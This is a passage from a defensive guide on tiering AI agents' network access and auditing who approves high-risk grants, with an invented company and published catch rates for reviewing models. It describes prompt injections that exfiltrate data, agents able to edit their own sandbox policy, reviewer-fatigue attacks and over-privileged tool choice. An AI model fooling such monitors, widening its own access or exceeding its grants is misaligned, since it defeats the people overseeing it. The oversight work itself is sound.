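Rules can separate requests to the same host by method and path. METR's platform allows only read requests with almost no content in the body to hosts on its ordinary allowlist, but further rules can allow other methods on named paths. NVIDIA's OpenShell can add similar limits to its rules for each program, such as read requests only on certain paths.

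METR notes that read-only rules don't control what data an agent puts in the path, query or headers of a request, or what the host does with a read request. Some badly designed services delete or change things when they receive one.

Path rules don't check accounts either, as METR notes. METR's proxy can add a credential to a request so that the agent never holds it, but an agent could still send another key in a different header or in the query. If Cowork legitimately uploads files for its user, a path rule alone would not have stopped the upload to the attacker's account, because both uploads could use the same path.

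Finer rules also take work. The proxy has to decrypt traffic, which on METR's platform breaks programs that accept only the original site's certificate. The rules also have to account for small differences in spelling. For example, a rule for one path doesn't cover the same path in capital letters, even though the host may treat the two as identical.

The reviewer should usually start with whole hosts and split only those in the high tier, where a narrower rule would change the result. Splitting a host creates two destinations in the inventory, one for reading and one for writing. The reviewer should move the reading destination to a lower tier only after a test shows that a harmless write request fails.

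### The objection that risk depends on the task

A fixed tier ignores what the agent is doing. Sending a customer an order number is harmless, but sending the whole customer list through the same gateway could cause serious harm. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue that a standing permission covers everything an agent may ever do, and that the agent should have less access than that for most requests.

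In this design, a server turns each user request into a short-lived certificate that can narrow the agent's standing permissions but not extend them. If a user asks for a summary of recent records, the certificate allows the agent to read those records, and the server hides the export tool even though the agent's credential permits exports. The server bases the certificate only on the user's own message, so text in an attachment can't widen it.

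The test results are promising but show that reading a request correctly is difficult. In 306 trials with language models, the system completed no unsafe actions. In about 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the set-up, it accepted more authority than the request justified, but only as drafts that it didn't carry out. A stricter method removed these drafts but also stopped much of the useful work. The tasks were mostly synthetic, and Zhu and Wang tested the design on a system from their own earlier work.

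Tiers are still necessary, although the objection is right about individual requests. Someone has to set the standing permission before any request arrives, and a malicious instruction may change the task halfway through. The tier should therefore reflect the worst task the controls allow, and a per-request check can then narrow the agent's access.

If two agents use the same host and only one of them holds customer records, the host's tier should reflect the agent with the records. If that tier seems too strict for the other agent, the company can enforce a separate route for each agent and tier the routes separately.

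### The 44 destinations in tiers

The invented company asked the six questions about each direct destination, then applied the rules for intermediaries and failure edges:

| How the destination got on the list | Low | Medium | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named in the design document | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Granted, but not in the design document | 6 | 8 | 3 | 17 |
| Found only in the logs | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
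| **Total** | **18** | **14** | **12** | **44** |

Half of the high-risk destinations were in the design document: the package mirror, the code host, the mail gateway, the mail tool server, the ticket system and a service that puts new software into production. A review of only unfamiliar hosts would have missed all six, because the designers expected them.

The three destinations in the second row are uploads.example.net, a connector to a file store that can share documents with strangers, and a local socket. The company treated the socket as high-risk because nobody had established which program it connected to.

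The licence server and the two download hosts are in the high-risk tier because the logs don't show what these hosts accept or who else can use them. The logs show only that the agents or their set-up scripts contacted them. The licence server may move to the medium tier once the supplier answers the six questions.

The six recommended package hosts are rated medium risk only because the company's proxy allows only read requests to them. If that rule failed, an agent with a suitable credential could publish packages there, and the number of high-risk destinations would rise from 12 to 18. The company therefore tests the rule every 90 days, as often as it reviews high-risk grants.

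## Deciding who may approve a high-risk destination

The invented company requires a separate decision for every grant of access to a high-risk destination. The decision is useful only if the approver understands the destination and is free to refuse. In current products, many grants come from a hurried user, a default setting or a model, so a reviewer needs to know how each grant was made.

### One request from start to finish

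Suppose the coding agent has fixed a bug in a repository called support-tools. Its rule for the code host allows uploads to two other repositories, so the proxy blocks this upload. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes how the OpenShell sandbox can handle a blocked request, if an administrator has switched the feature on:

1. OpenShell refuses the request and tells the agent which host, port, program, method and path it refused.
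2. The agent drafts a rule that would allow the request and submits it through an address that exists only inside the sandbox.
3. OpenShell holds the draft as pending.
4. A developer reads the draft from outside the sandbox and approves or rejects it.
5. After an approval, OpenShell loads the rule into the running sandbox and the agent retries once. After a rejection, the agent receives the developer's reason and can draft a narrower rule.
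6. The log keeps every stage, from the refusal to the retry.

The developer approves the rule itself, and the agent's explanation is only supporting material. This is sensible because an agent that has read hostile instructions could write a persuasive case for a bad rule.

For a high-risk destination, a person responsible for the agent should make the request, even if the agent drafted the rule. The requester needs to state the task, the exact access, the data that could leave, the credential involved, and why a safer route won't do. The completed record for support-tools looks like this:

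| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent, mode and identity | coding agent, unattended, its own service account |
| Destination | code.example.org, port 443, HTTPS |
| Access requested | uploads to every company repository |
| Access approved | uploads to /support-tools.git/ only |
| Calling program | git |
| Purpose | bug fixes assigned by the support team |
| Data that may leave | that repository's source code, no customer data |
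| Credential | token that can write to side branches but not the main branch |
| Safer route considered | a developer uploads each fix by hand; too slow for several fixes a day |
| Requester | Ines Falk, who runs the coding agent |
| Approver | Tomas Reuter, who runs the code host |
| Decision | approved with narrower access, 2 December 2026 |
| Where the rule is | policy file, change 311 |
| Test | upload to support-tools succeeded, upload to an unlisted repository failed |
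| Expires | 29 January 2027, when the project ends |

The request widens an existing grant, so the company still has 44 direct destinations. Recording both the requested and the approved access shows that Reuter changed something, which is some evidence that he read the request.

The rule takes effect when the company merges change 311 and the proxy loads the new file. OpenShell also keeps its policy in a single text file, which NVIDIA says a company can put under version control and review like code. If the policy format has no field for an end date, a scheduled job can enforce the end date by removing the line on 29 January. The job can then repeat the connection test, which should fail.

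### Why the requester should not approve

Falk wants the fixes to go out, so she has a reason to say yes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody who benefits from an agent's output should oversee it, and that the overseer should have the expertise to judge it. Many products let the person who benefits also do the overseeing. In the University of Cambridge's guide to Docker sandboxes, a user whose agent is blocked reads the log and allows the domain if the project needs it. That check is reasonable for a package registry but too weak for a mail gateway.

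The same conflict arises between models. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI gives approval decisions to a separate agent. The working agent's training rewards finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle.

Reuter's knowledge of the code host matters because a request can look harmless to anyone else. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. A host name can be just as uninformative. Reuter knows which of the company's repositories start a deployment when new code arrives, but Falk may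 not.

Anthropic considered users' knowledge when it designed its products. Most Claude Code users are developers who can read a shell command, so asking them for approval is at least plausible. Most Claude Cowork users are not developers, and Anthropic says administrators should set an absolute boundary when an approval requires expertise that typical users lack. In Cowork's original design, no component had the authority to grant an exception.

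An approver must have the authority to refuse, because otherwise the approval only adds a name to the record. Reuter must be able to delay Falk's project without her manager's consent. Some refusals should also apply to everyone, and NVIDIA recommends company-wide denylists that no user's approval can override.

A refusal should make clear how much it rules out. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If Reuter refuses because the code must stay inside the company, the agent should not then try a file-sharing host.

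### Keeping the policy out of the agent's hands

Separating the two people achieves little if the agent can edit the policy file. NVIDIA's red team says that an agent must be unable to change its own configuration files, wherever they are, and that the software should not let a user approve such a change. A person should have to edit the file directly. These files can define commands that run outside the sandbox, so one edit may remove every other limit. OpenShell's drafting feature fits the spirit of this rule because a draft has no effect until somebody outside the sandbox accepts it.

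A configuration file can also take effect before anyone has approved it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before a Claude Code user had consented. In the simplest case, a repository's settings file defined a command that ran at start-up, before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder. Whoever wrote the repository had in effect approved the command. Claude Code now ignores these settings until the user accepts the trust prompt.

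GitLab's Code Owners feature requires named owners to approve policy changes. GitLab's example assigns the policy file to a group of security reviewers, and GitLab also recommends blocking direct uploads to the default branch. According to GitLab (2026), these approval rules apply whether a developer or an agent opened the change. The list of owners also needs an owner, since otherwise somebody could remove the approval requirement and then change the policy.

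### Six kinds of approver

An auditor will find six kinds of approver behind existing grants:

| Approver | Example in a current product | What the decision covers |
|---|---|---|
| A named person | A code owner accepts a change to GitLab's policy file | One change |
| An administrator's default | Codex rules that users cannot override | Every user under those rules |
| An inherited group rule | A GitLab group owner sets a tool to "Always Allow" | Every project in the group that has no stricter rule |
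| A user's click | An operator approves a blocked host in NVIDIA's NemoClaw | That host, for the life of the sandbox |
| A reviewing model | Codex's automatic review, or auto mode in Claude Code | Usually one action |
| Nobody | An older Docker account still has its "allow all" default | Every host without a deny rule |

A real person chose each default or inherited rule, but perhaps without considering this agent or this host. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* explains that projects inherit their group's rules and can only make them stricter. The group owner is therefore the approver, even for a project created after the owner set the rule. The audit record should include the date of the rule as well as the owner's name.

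An approval can last much longer than the operator expects. NemoClaw runs agents inside OpenShell and shows the operator each blocked host. According to NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests*, pressing "a" approves one request "for the current session", and pressing "A" and confirming approves all pending requests. Approved hosts stay open until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox. NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval* adds that approvals survive restarts, although an earlier version of NVIDIA's instructions said they ended when the sandbox stopped. An auditor therefore needs to check how long approvals last in the installed version.

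A fixed rule can approve requests too. A code change submitted to OpenShell by zredlined (2026) adds a checker that analyses what each proposed rule would change. If a proposal raises no new concerns, the checker approves it within about a second. It leaves the others for a person. But *Use Policy Advisor* says the feature does not grant access automatically, so this is another setting to check on the installed version. If the checker is active, the record should name it as the approver and also name whoever enabled it.

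If nobody approved a destination that an agent can reach, the product usually shipped with an open default. Docker now denies all destinations by default, but accounts that predate the change still allow everything except what a deny rule blocks. In GitLab, a tool with no rule at any level defaults to "Always Allow", but if the rules service fails, the agent receives no tools.

### What a high approval rate shows

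Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97% in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A rate this high suggests inattention but doesn't prove it on its own. If 3% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but so would a reviewer who refuses 3% at random and catches only 3% of the bad requests.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read some prompts closely. This is imperfect evidence of how they treat other prompts, though, because they may reject a plan that is safe but not what they wanted.

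Planting a bad request is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer would. The study also supported a product change that Anthropic wanted to make. Even so, real developers could refuse dangerous commands three times as often and still miss most of them.

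Some users stop reviewing altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports about agents and files, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Attackers may exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

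The obvious remedy is to ask less often. Claude Code's sandbox cut prompts by 84%. A reduction of that size would turn 50 prompts into eight and keep the user in the early part of the session, where testers did best. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires, without testing human subjects. In its model, sending more requests to a person can make the whole system less safe.

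A company can also test its own approvers with planted requests. Reuter sees few requests, so he is less likely to be tired, but the company will take longer to learn how good he is. If he catches three planted requests out of three, his true catch rate could still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence.

### How well reviewing models do

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a quick filter that errs on the side of blocking, followed by a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls at Anthropic, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The full process blocked 0.4%, but it also missed more dangerous actions than the filter alone.

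Anthropic and OpenAI have published these catch rates:

| Reviewing model | Test | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, original auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 83% |
| Claude Code, original auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 94.3% |
| Claude Code, by August 2026 | The dangerous commands from the 1,053-tester study | 89% |
| Claude Code, after fixes | Synthetic attacks written by Apollo Research | 93% |
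| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of an overeager agent | 90.3% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Hard monitoring test, counting a catch if the reviewer would refuse any action in the run | 96.1% |

These tests are too different to rank the products. The 83% is the most realistic figure because the actions were real, but with only 52 cases the true miss rate could be about 9% to 30%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. This was partly because the reviewing model doesn't check edits to files inside the project.

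Anthropic also commissioned a comparison that tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. They never succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but succeeded 5.83% of the time against Codex with automatic review. The comparison reveals little about Claude Code's reviewer, because the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time when Claude ran without it. It is more informative about Codex's reviewer, because the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and no review. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer after the test.

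When Anthropic's model misses a dangerous action, it has usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user consented. It may treat a request to "clean up" a code change as permission to overwrite the history, or an earlier approval as permission for a similar action. This is a serious weakness for high-risk destinations, because permission to upload one thing shouldn't cover the next.

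In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and were not reviewed. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720. Codex took a safer route after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security and that testers misled it into approving commands.

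On this evidence, a reviewing model is better than a tired user clicking through prompts. Neither company has compared a reviewing model with a specialist deciding a single documented request, as in Reuter's case. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The invented company can have a model screen each request and refuse the plainly bad ones, while a named person makes every high-risk approval.

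### Standing grants or permission for each task

Reuter's approval lasts until 29 January, whether or not the agent has a bug to fix. Critics of standing grants would give the agent access only while a task needs it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant whose GitHub token works with about 40 tools in every repository its user can access. Summarising one repository's open issues takes two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would be safer, but it would fail as soon as a task required a code change.

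Noyan (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. In Noyan's design, each department has a ceiling on its permissions, and a small model reads the task description and grants only the permissions the task seems to need. The evaluation uses 100 test tasks from an invented company and weights permissions by how dangerous they are. The ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the weighted permissions, and adding the model raised this to 84.4%.

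However, 21% of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed, and the 84.4% includes these mistaken removals. With Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, the share of tasks affected fell to 11%, but the system granted more unnecessary access. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable system must stay below 10%, and no configuration met that limit. If the invented coding agent ran 40 tasks a day, a 21% failure rate would interrupt about eight of them, and somebody would have to deal with each one.

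Making the model stricter or more lenient may not solve this. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models both left out permissions a task needed and granted sensitive ones it didn't need.

Users may block fewer excessive actions when they write their own rules than when they decide on each action individually. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. One group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and another decided on every action individually. The rules cut prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions.

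The participants had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions those prompts covered, while the group that reviewed every action individually approved 40% of excessive actions. Yan's study shows that an "ask" rule decides very little in advance, but it doesn't show that a specialist's standing rules would fail in this way.

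Each approach has different costs:

| | Standing grant | A model narrows access for each task | A person approves each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | Few, once the rule works | 11% or 21% of tasks in Noyan's main comparison | Depends on the person |
| Delay | None after the first approval | Around a second | Until somebody answers |
| Burden on people | A periodic review | Dealing with tasks that fail | Heavy, and attention falls |
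| Audit | One decision to check, but the grant is open between tasks | Many automated decisions, which an auditor can only sample | A record of every use, though perhaps a careless one |

Noyan adds that an auditor can repeat an old decision if the company runs its own model and keeps the version fixed. A model hosted by an outside provider may have changed since then.

NVIDIA's red team recommends that a user approve every instance of an action that would break the sandbox's limits, such as a connection to an unlisted host. It warns that "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." Under that policy, approving a harmless request would also allow a harmful one to the same host the next day. NVIDIA's own NemoClaw doesn't follow this advice, since one click keeps a host open for as long as the sandbox exists.

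Applying this advice to all traffic would wear reviewers out with prompts, so NVIDIA reserves it for exceptions to the allowlist. OpenAI's *Auto-review* similarly recommends that, when a model does the reviewing and too many ordinary actions need review, developers change the sandbox's limits instead of teaching the model to keep approving those actions.

When an agent keeps needing the same extra access, someone should decide deliberately whether to allow it routinely. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval clicks may reflect fatigue more than preference, so they are poor evidence for that decision. Parkinson and colleagues propose that extra access expire automatically and that persistent demand prompt the agent's owner to reconsider its normal permissions. They have not tested the full design, but a company can adopt this part without new technology.

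In the invented company, a click now allows one use of an unlisted host. A second request for the same host within a month goes to a named approver, with a record like the one for support-tools. For high-risk destinations, the approver sets an end date and the most the agent may do, and a model can narrow that access for each task. If the model wrongly withholds something, it can restore access only up to the approver's limit.

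## Auditing the number of high-risk grants and their approvers

The invented company's approval rules cover new requests, but most of its high-risk grants are older than the rules. An audit counts the high-risk grants, finds the decision behind each one, and checks whether the company still needs the grant. Some of the 12 high-risk destinations are open to two or three agents, so there are 19 grants to examine.

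### Seven measures

Let H be the number of high-risk grants and R the number of those with an approval on record. An approval is on record if the auditor can find a document from the time of the decision that names both the destination and the approver.

| Measure | Formula | What a bad value suggests | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk grants in total | H | Agents have more dangerous access than their work needs | The agents do more work than before, or the auditor looked harder |
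| High-risk grants per agent | H, counted separately for each agent | One agent combines too many dangerous functions | That agent does several jobs |
| No approval on record | (H − R) / H | Access appears without anybody deciding | The decision is older than the company's records |
| Approved by the requester | grants with the same requester and approver / R | People wave through their own requests | Only that person understood the service |
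| Busiest approver's share | grants decided by the busiest approver / R | Hurried decisions, and nobody to take over | One specialist runs most of the services |
| Unused in 90 days | grants with no recorded use / H | The company could remove them | A yearly job, emergency access or a gap in the logs |
| Age since last review | audit date − date of last review | Nobody has reconsidered the grant | Nothing relevant has changed |

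The two shares about approvers divide by R because a grant with no known approver can't be attributed to anyone. The other shares divide by H so that they include unrecorded grants. An approver can be a person, a default setting or a reviewing model, and in many companies a default probably accounts for the most grants.

The auditor should report the age of the oldest grant and the number of grants overdue for review, rather than the average age, which can hide a few very old grants among many new ones.

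### The invented audit

The auditor listed the 19 grants on 4 December 2026. "Used" means that the agent contacted the destination in the previous 90 days:

| Destination | Coding agent | Support agent | Coordinating agent | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | used | unused | no grant | Brandt |
| Mail gateway | no grant | used | unused | Brandt |
| Mail tool server | no grant | used | used | Brandt |
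| Ticket system | used | used | used | Brandt |
| File-store connector | unused | unused | no grant | Brandt |
| Code host | used | no grant | unused | Reuter |
| Deployment service | used | no grant | no grant | Reuter |
| uploads.example.net | unused | no grant | no grant | its requester |
| Local socket | unused | no grant | no grant | its requester |
| licence.example.net | used | no grant | no grant | nobody on record |
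| Two download hosts | used (two grants) | no grant | no grant | nobody on record |

Hanna Brandt, who runs most of the company's internal services, approved 11 grants. Tomas Reuter approved three.

The inventory listed the approver of uploads.example.net as unknown. The history of the sandbox file shows that a developer wanted to send test files there, allowed all of *.example.net, and accepted the change himself. The same rule also allowed access to the licence server, but his note doesn't mention it, so that grant has no approval on record. The author of the set-up script may never have known about the two download hosts.

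The same developer approved his own request for the local socket. Network logs don't record local socket use, so the auditor checked the machine itself. The socket had led to a test database that no longer exists.

The company decided to remove the seven unused grants, all of which had an approval on record. This changes the measures as follows:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk grants | 19 | 12 |
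| Coding, support and coordinating agent | 10, 5 and 4 | 7, 3 and 2 |
| No approval on record | 3 of 19 (16%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Approved by the requester | 2 of 16 (13%) | 0 of 9 |
| Busiest approver's share | 11 of 16 (69%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| Unused in 90 days | 7 of 19 (37%) | 0 of 12 |
| Last review over 90 days ago, or never | 10 of 19 (53%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |

Two of the percentages got worse even though every removal made the company safer. A manager who saw only the percentages might conclude that the clean-up had failed, so the report should always give the counts behind them.

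The oldest review, of the file-store connector, was 14 months old. All seven unused grants were overdue for review, while the nine recorded grants still in use had each been reviewed within the previous 90 days. This is unsurprising, because people rarely have a reason to look at an idle grant.

Deleting a line from the inventory doesn't remove the grant it lists. To remove access to uploads.example.net, the company had to replace the wildcard with the names of the two other hosts it needs. This also closed off a way for customer data to leak through ticket notes. The coordinating agent lost its own access to the code host and the mail gateway, but it can still ask the other agents to use them.

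Nobody has ever decided whether to approve three of the remaining 12 grants. The company gave them to Reuter with a two-week deadline, partly to avoid adding to Brandt's share. Reuter may refuse the download hosts if the package mirror can supply the same files.

Brandt's 69% could mean that she approves whatever arrives, or that she runs the services involved. Her refusals would help to tell these apart, but the 19 grants include only approved requests, so an auditor also needs the requests she rejected or narrowed. If there are none, a planted request that she should refuse is a fairer test than the percentage.

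### Checking an approval against its evidence

A completed form proves only that somebody completed a form. For the coding agent's permission to upload to the support-tools repository, which Reuter approved on 2 December, the auditor can check the record against the systems it describes:

1. Find change 311 in the version history. Reuter should have accepted it himself, before the proxy loaded the new rule.
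2. Compare the rule now running with the approved access, which was uploads by git to /support-tools.git/ only.
3. Look up the token's permissions on the code host and confirm that it can't write to the main branch.
4. Repeat both connection tests, one to support-tools and one to an unlisted repository.
5. Match the uploads in the proxy log to bug fixes that the support team assigned.
6. Find the scheduled job that will remove the rule on 29 January.

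The auditor should take this evidence directly from the systems, not from screenshots that Reuter or the requester supplies. The grant also covers uploads to two older repositories, and each needs its own record.

An approval can be genuine and still cover less than the agent can do. Brandt had approved the coding agent to read tickets, but the agent's credential also let it edit them. The company limited the credential to read-only access, which needed no new decision. To keep the editing rights, it would have needed Brandt to review them as a new request.

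Approval dates are worth checking separately, because an approval dated after the first recorded use suggests that somebody wrote it to fill a gap in the records. A slow ticketing system can produce the same pattern.

### When there are too many grants to check

The invented auditor could examine all 19 grants. A large company might have 2,000, and reading every approval would take months. The auditor can instead check a random sample, choosing its size with the same formula used for destinations that a log misses. If 5% of the grants have some fault, a sample of 59 has about a 0.95^59, or 4.8%, chance of containing none of them. It therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one. By this formula, a sample of 58 falls just short of 95%. The same sample of 59 is slightly more likely to include a faulty grant in a smaller inventory. If ten of 200 grants are faulty, the chance is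 about 97%.

If the auditor finds no fault in the sample, this company could still have nearly 100 faulty grants.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every fault in the sample. If the auditor spots only 80% of them, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 91%, and the sample must grow to 74 grants to bring it back to 95%.

A random sample can easily miss rare faults. If one badly written group rule created ten of the 2,000 grants, a sample of 59 has only about a 26% chance of including any of them. A script can search the full inventory for wildcards, missing approvals, matching requesters and approvers, and services with open internet access. The auditor can examine every match and keep the random sample for faults that only a person can recognise, such as a purpose that no longer makes sense. A random number generator should choose the sample, since an approver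 asked for examples will probably choose the ones that look best.

### How the counts mislead

The easiest way to reduce the number of grants is to write a broader rule, but this can give agents more access. If an administrator replaces twenty named hosts with one wildcard, the count falls by 19 while the agent gains access to every other host the wildcard matches. Combining three agents under one account similarly turns three grants into one and gives each agent the access the others needed. The auditor should count open-ended rules separately from grants to named hosts.

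A company can also lower its count by moving destinations from the high tier to the medium tier. This is legitimate if a new control has changed the answers to the six risk questions, as a firewall around the invented package mirror would. To tell real improvements from relabelling, the auditor can apply last quarter's tiers to this quarter's list and ask for the evidence behind every difference.

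High-risk grants differ in how much access they could give an agent. The mirror is only one of the coding agent's ten high-risk grants, but if someone took over the mirror, that grant alone would let the agent reach the whole internet. An agent with ten narrow grants may be safer than an agent with only that one. An audit should therefore show each agent's count beside what the graph shows it can reach by design and the minimum number of failures that would let it reach any public host.

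Grants can also be more dangerous together than apart. In their elastic-privilege proposal, Parkinson and colleagues follow a rule published by Meta and forbid a session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. An auditor who only counts grants would see three ordinary permissions. The proposed system also tracks what an agent has read, so once private data has entered a session, the agent can't regain the right to publish by giving up access to the source.

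A more thorough audit usually finds more high-risk grants. If nobody had read the invented company's logs, it would have reported only 16 high-risk grants and no unrecorded approvals. A target for the total number of high-risk grants would reward less thorough audits, so a company should set targets for overdue reviews and missing approvals instead.

Parkinson and colleagues describe a limit on any such audit. A system that issues permissions can count only the ones it issued. A token that a tool server kept from an earlier job still gives access, but it won't be in the total.

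### How common unused permissions are

The invented company had not used 37% of its high-risk grants. Published figures are often far worse, but they measure different things. Microsoft (2023), cited by Parkinson and colleagues, reported that cloud accounts used 1% of their permissions and that more than 60% of accounts with cloud permissions were completely inactive.

Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* gives newer figures, from 209 million accounts of people and programs. The accounts used 2% of the permissions granted to them, and Microsoft classed half of the permissions as high-risk. Programs' accounts used 3% of their permissions.

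The data come from customers of a Microsoft product that finds excess permissions, so they may not represent other companies. Using 2% of the actions in cloud roles is also not comparable with using 63% of the grants to named hosts, because a single role can bundle many actions and a program may need only a few of them. The share of program accounts that were inactive for 90 days, with no login or use, may be a more useful measure. It fell from 80% to 40% in a year. Microsoft credits its product for the drop, but a change in the mix of customers could have contributed.

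The proposal also says that 99.8% of automated workflows on GitHub had too much access. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows, which are scripts that build, test or publish software, and found that nearly all could write to their project's code as well as read it. The study measured what access workflows had, not whether they used it. Its dataset also left out projects whose workflows neither updated the project nor used GitHub's programming interface, so some of the remaining workflows did need write access. GitHub gave every workflow write access by default at the time, so the 99.8% is best read as evidence that almost nobody changes a default.

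That habit seems to have persisted after GitHub let developers declare narrower permissions. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found no such declaration in 71.2% of its sample of about 380 workflows.

Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025), in *Granite*, came closer to an audit of use by running workflows and recording the permissions that each step used. They counted a job as over-privileged if at least one of its steps didn't use every permission the job had. Of the 39 jobs they ran successfully, 38 were over-privileged, or 14 when they ignored permissions to read public data. They had picked these jobs from a group they already considered over-privileged, so neither number is an estimate for GitHub as a whole. They estimated that 46.3% of a wider set of 12,915 jobs were over-privileged.

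The drop from 38 to 14 is a good reason to define "unused" before counting. The study also shows that an unused permission may still be necessary. One popular add-on needs permission to read proposed code changes when such a change starts the workflow, but needs no permission when an ordinary upload does. Somebody who watched only uploads would wrongly remove the permission.

A slightly shorter log could have missed the invented licence check in the same way. Before deleting an idle grant, the company asks the grant's owner about yearly and emergency uses, then blocks the grant for a month and watches for refused requests. Similarly, when Granite enforces a policy that omits a permission a step needs, the step's request fails and the developer can find the refusal in the log.

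### Use is not proof of need

An agent may use a powerful tool when a weaker one would have done the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested this in simulated tasks where either kind of tool was enough. According to Parkinson and colleagues' summary, six of the 11 models chose tools with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of the 544 scenarios. The rate may differ in real services, which are messier, but the result weakens the case for keeping a grant just because the logs show that the agent used it.

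Telling an agent how much privilege each tool has can make it less likely to choose an over-privileged one. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight models on the same scenarios. Labels that gave each tool's privilege and cost reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not reduce them. On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the choice of a powerful tool until the ordinary ones had failed. Adding an instruction to prefer low privilege worked better. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without a risky tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

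Even then, nearly half of the scenarios did not end in a safe completion. An auditor can take a few recorded uses of each high-risk grant and check whether a narrower grant would have been enough. According to the elastic-privilege proposal, frequent use is evidence that the work needs the access, but not that permanent access is safe.

### Changes that force an early review

High-risk grants come up for review every 90 days, but remote tools can change between approval and the next review. Anthropic therefore recommends treating any remote tool from outside its reviewed directory as untrusted and trying it on fake data first.

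The code behind an approved name can also change. In March 2025, an attacker took over a widely used GitHub add-on and redirected its existing version labels to a malicious copy, which printed credentials into workflow logs. Moazen and colleagues cite an estimate of 23,000 affected projects. A project that had approved the add-on by its version label could run the malicious code without a new approval. Referring to code by a fingerprint of its contents prevents this substitution, but Koishybayev and colleagues found fingerprints in only about 1% of references to outside add-ons. A fingerprint also doesn't cover other code that the add-on loads by name.

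These changes should start a review at once:

| Change | How the company can notice it | What to review |
|---|---|---|
| A remote tool's definition differs from the saved copy | A daily comparison | Every grant to that tool server |
| Outside code changes under the same version label | A comparison of fingerprints | The script that loads it and the hosts it contacts |
| A credential gains permissions | A regular export from the service that issued it | Every grant that uses the credential |
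| The network rules around an intermediary change | A new search of the graph | Every agent that can reach the intermediary |
| A prohibited destination answers | The monthly connection test | All grants in that environment |
| An agent receives new data, tools or a more capable model | A step in the release checklist | All of that agent's high-risk grants |
| An approver leaves or changes jobs | A notice from the personnel department | Who now owns that person's decisions |

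A remote tool can also change its behaviour without changing its definition, and comparing definitions will not detect this. Repeating a few test calls with fake data would catch some of these changes. For the rest, the company depends on being told by the supplier or on the next scheduled review.

A review should end with a person renewing the grant. If nobody renews it by the due date, the safer default is to let it lapse, with a warning to its owner a week or two before.

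### What PCI DSS and NIST require

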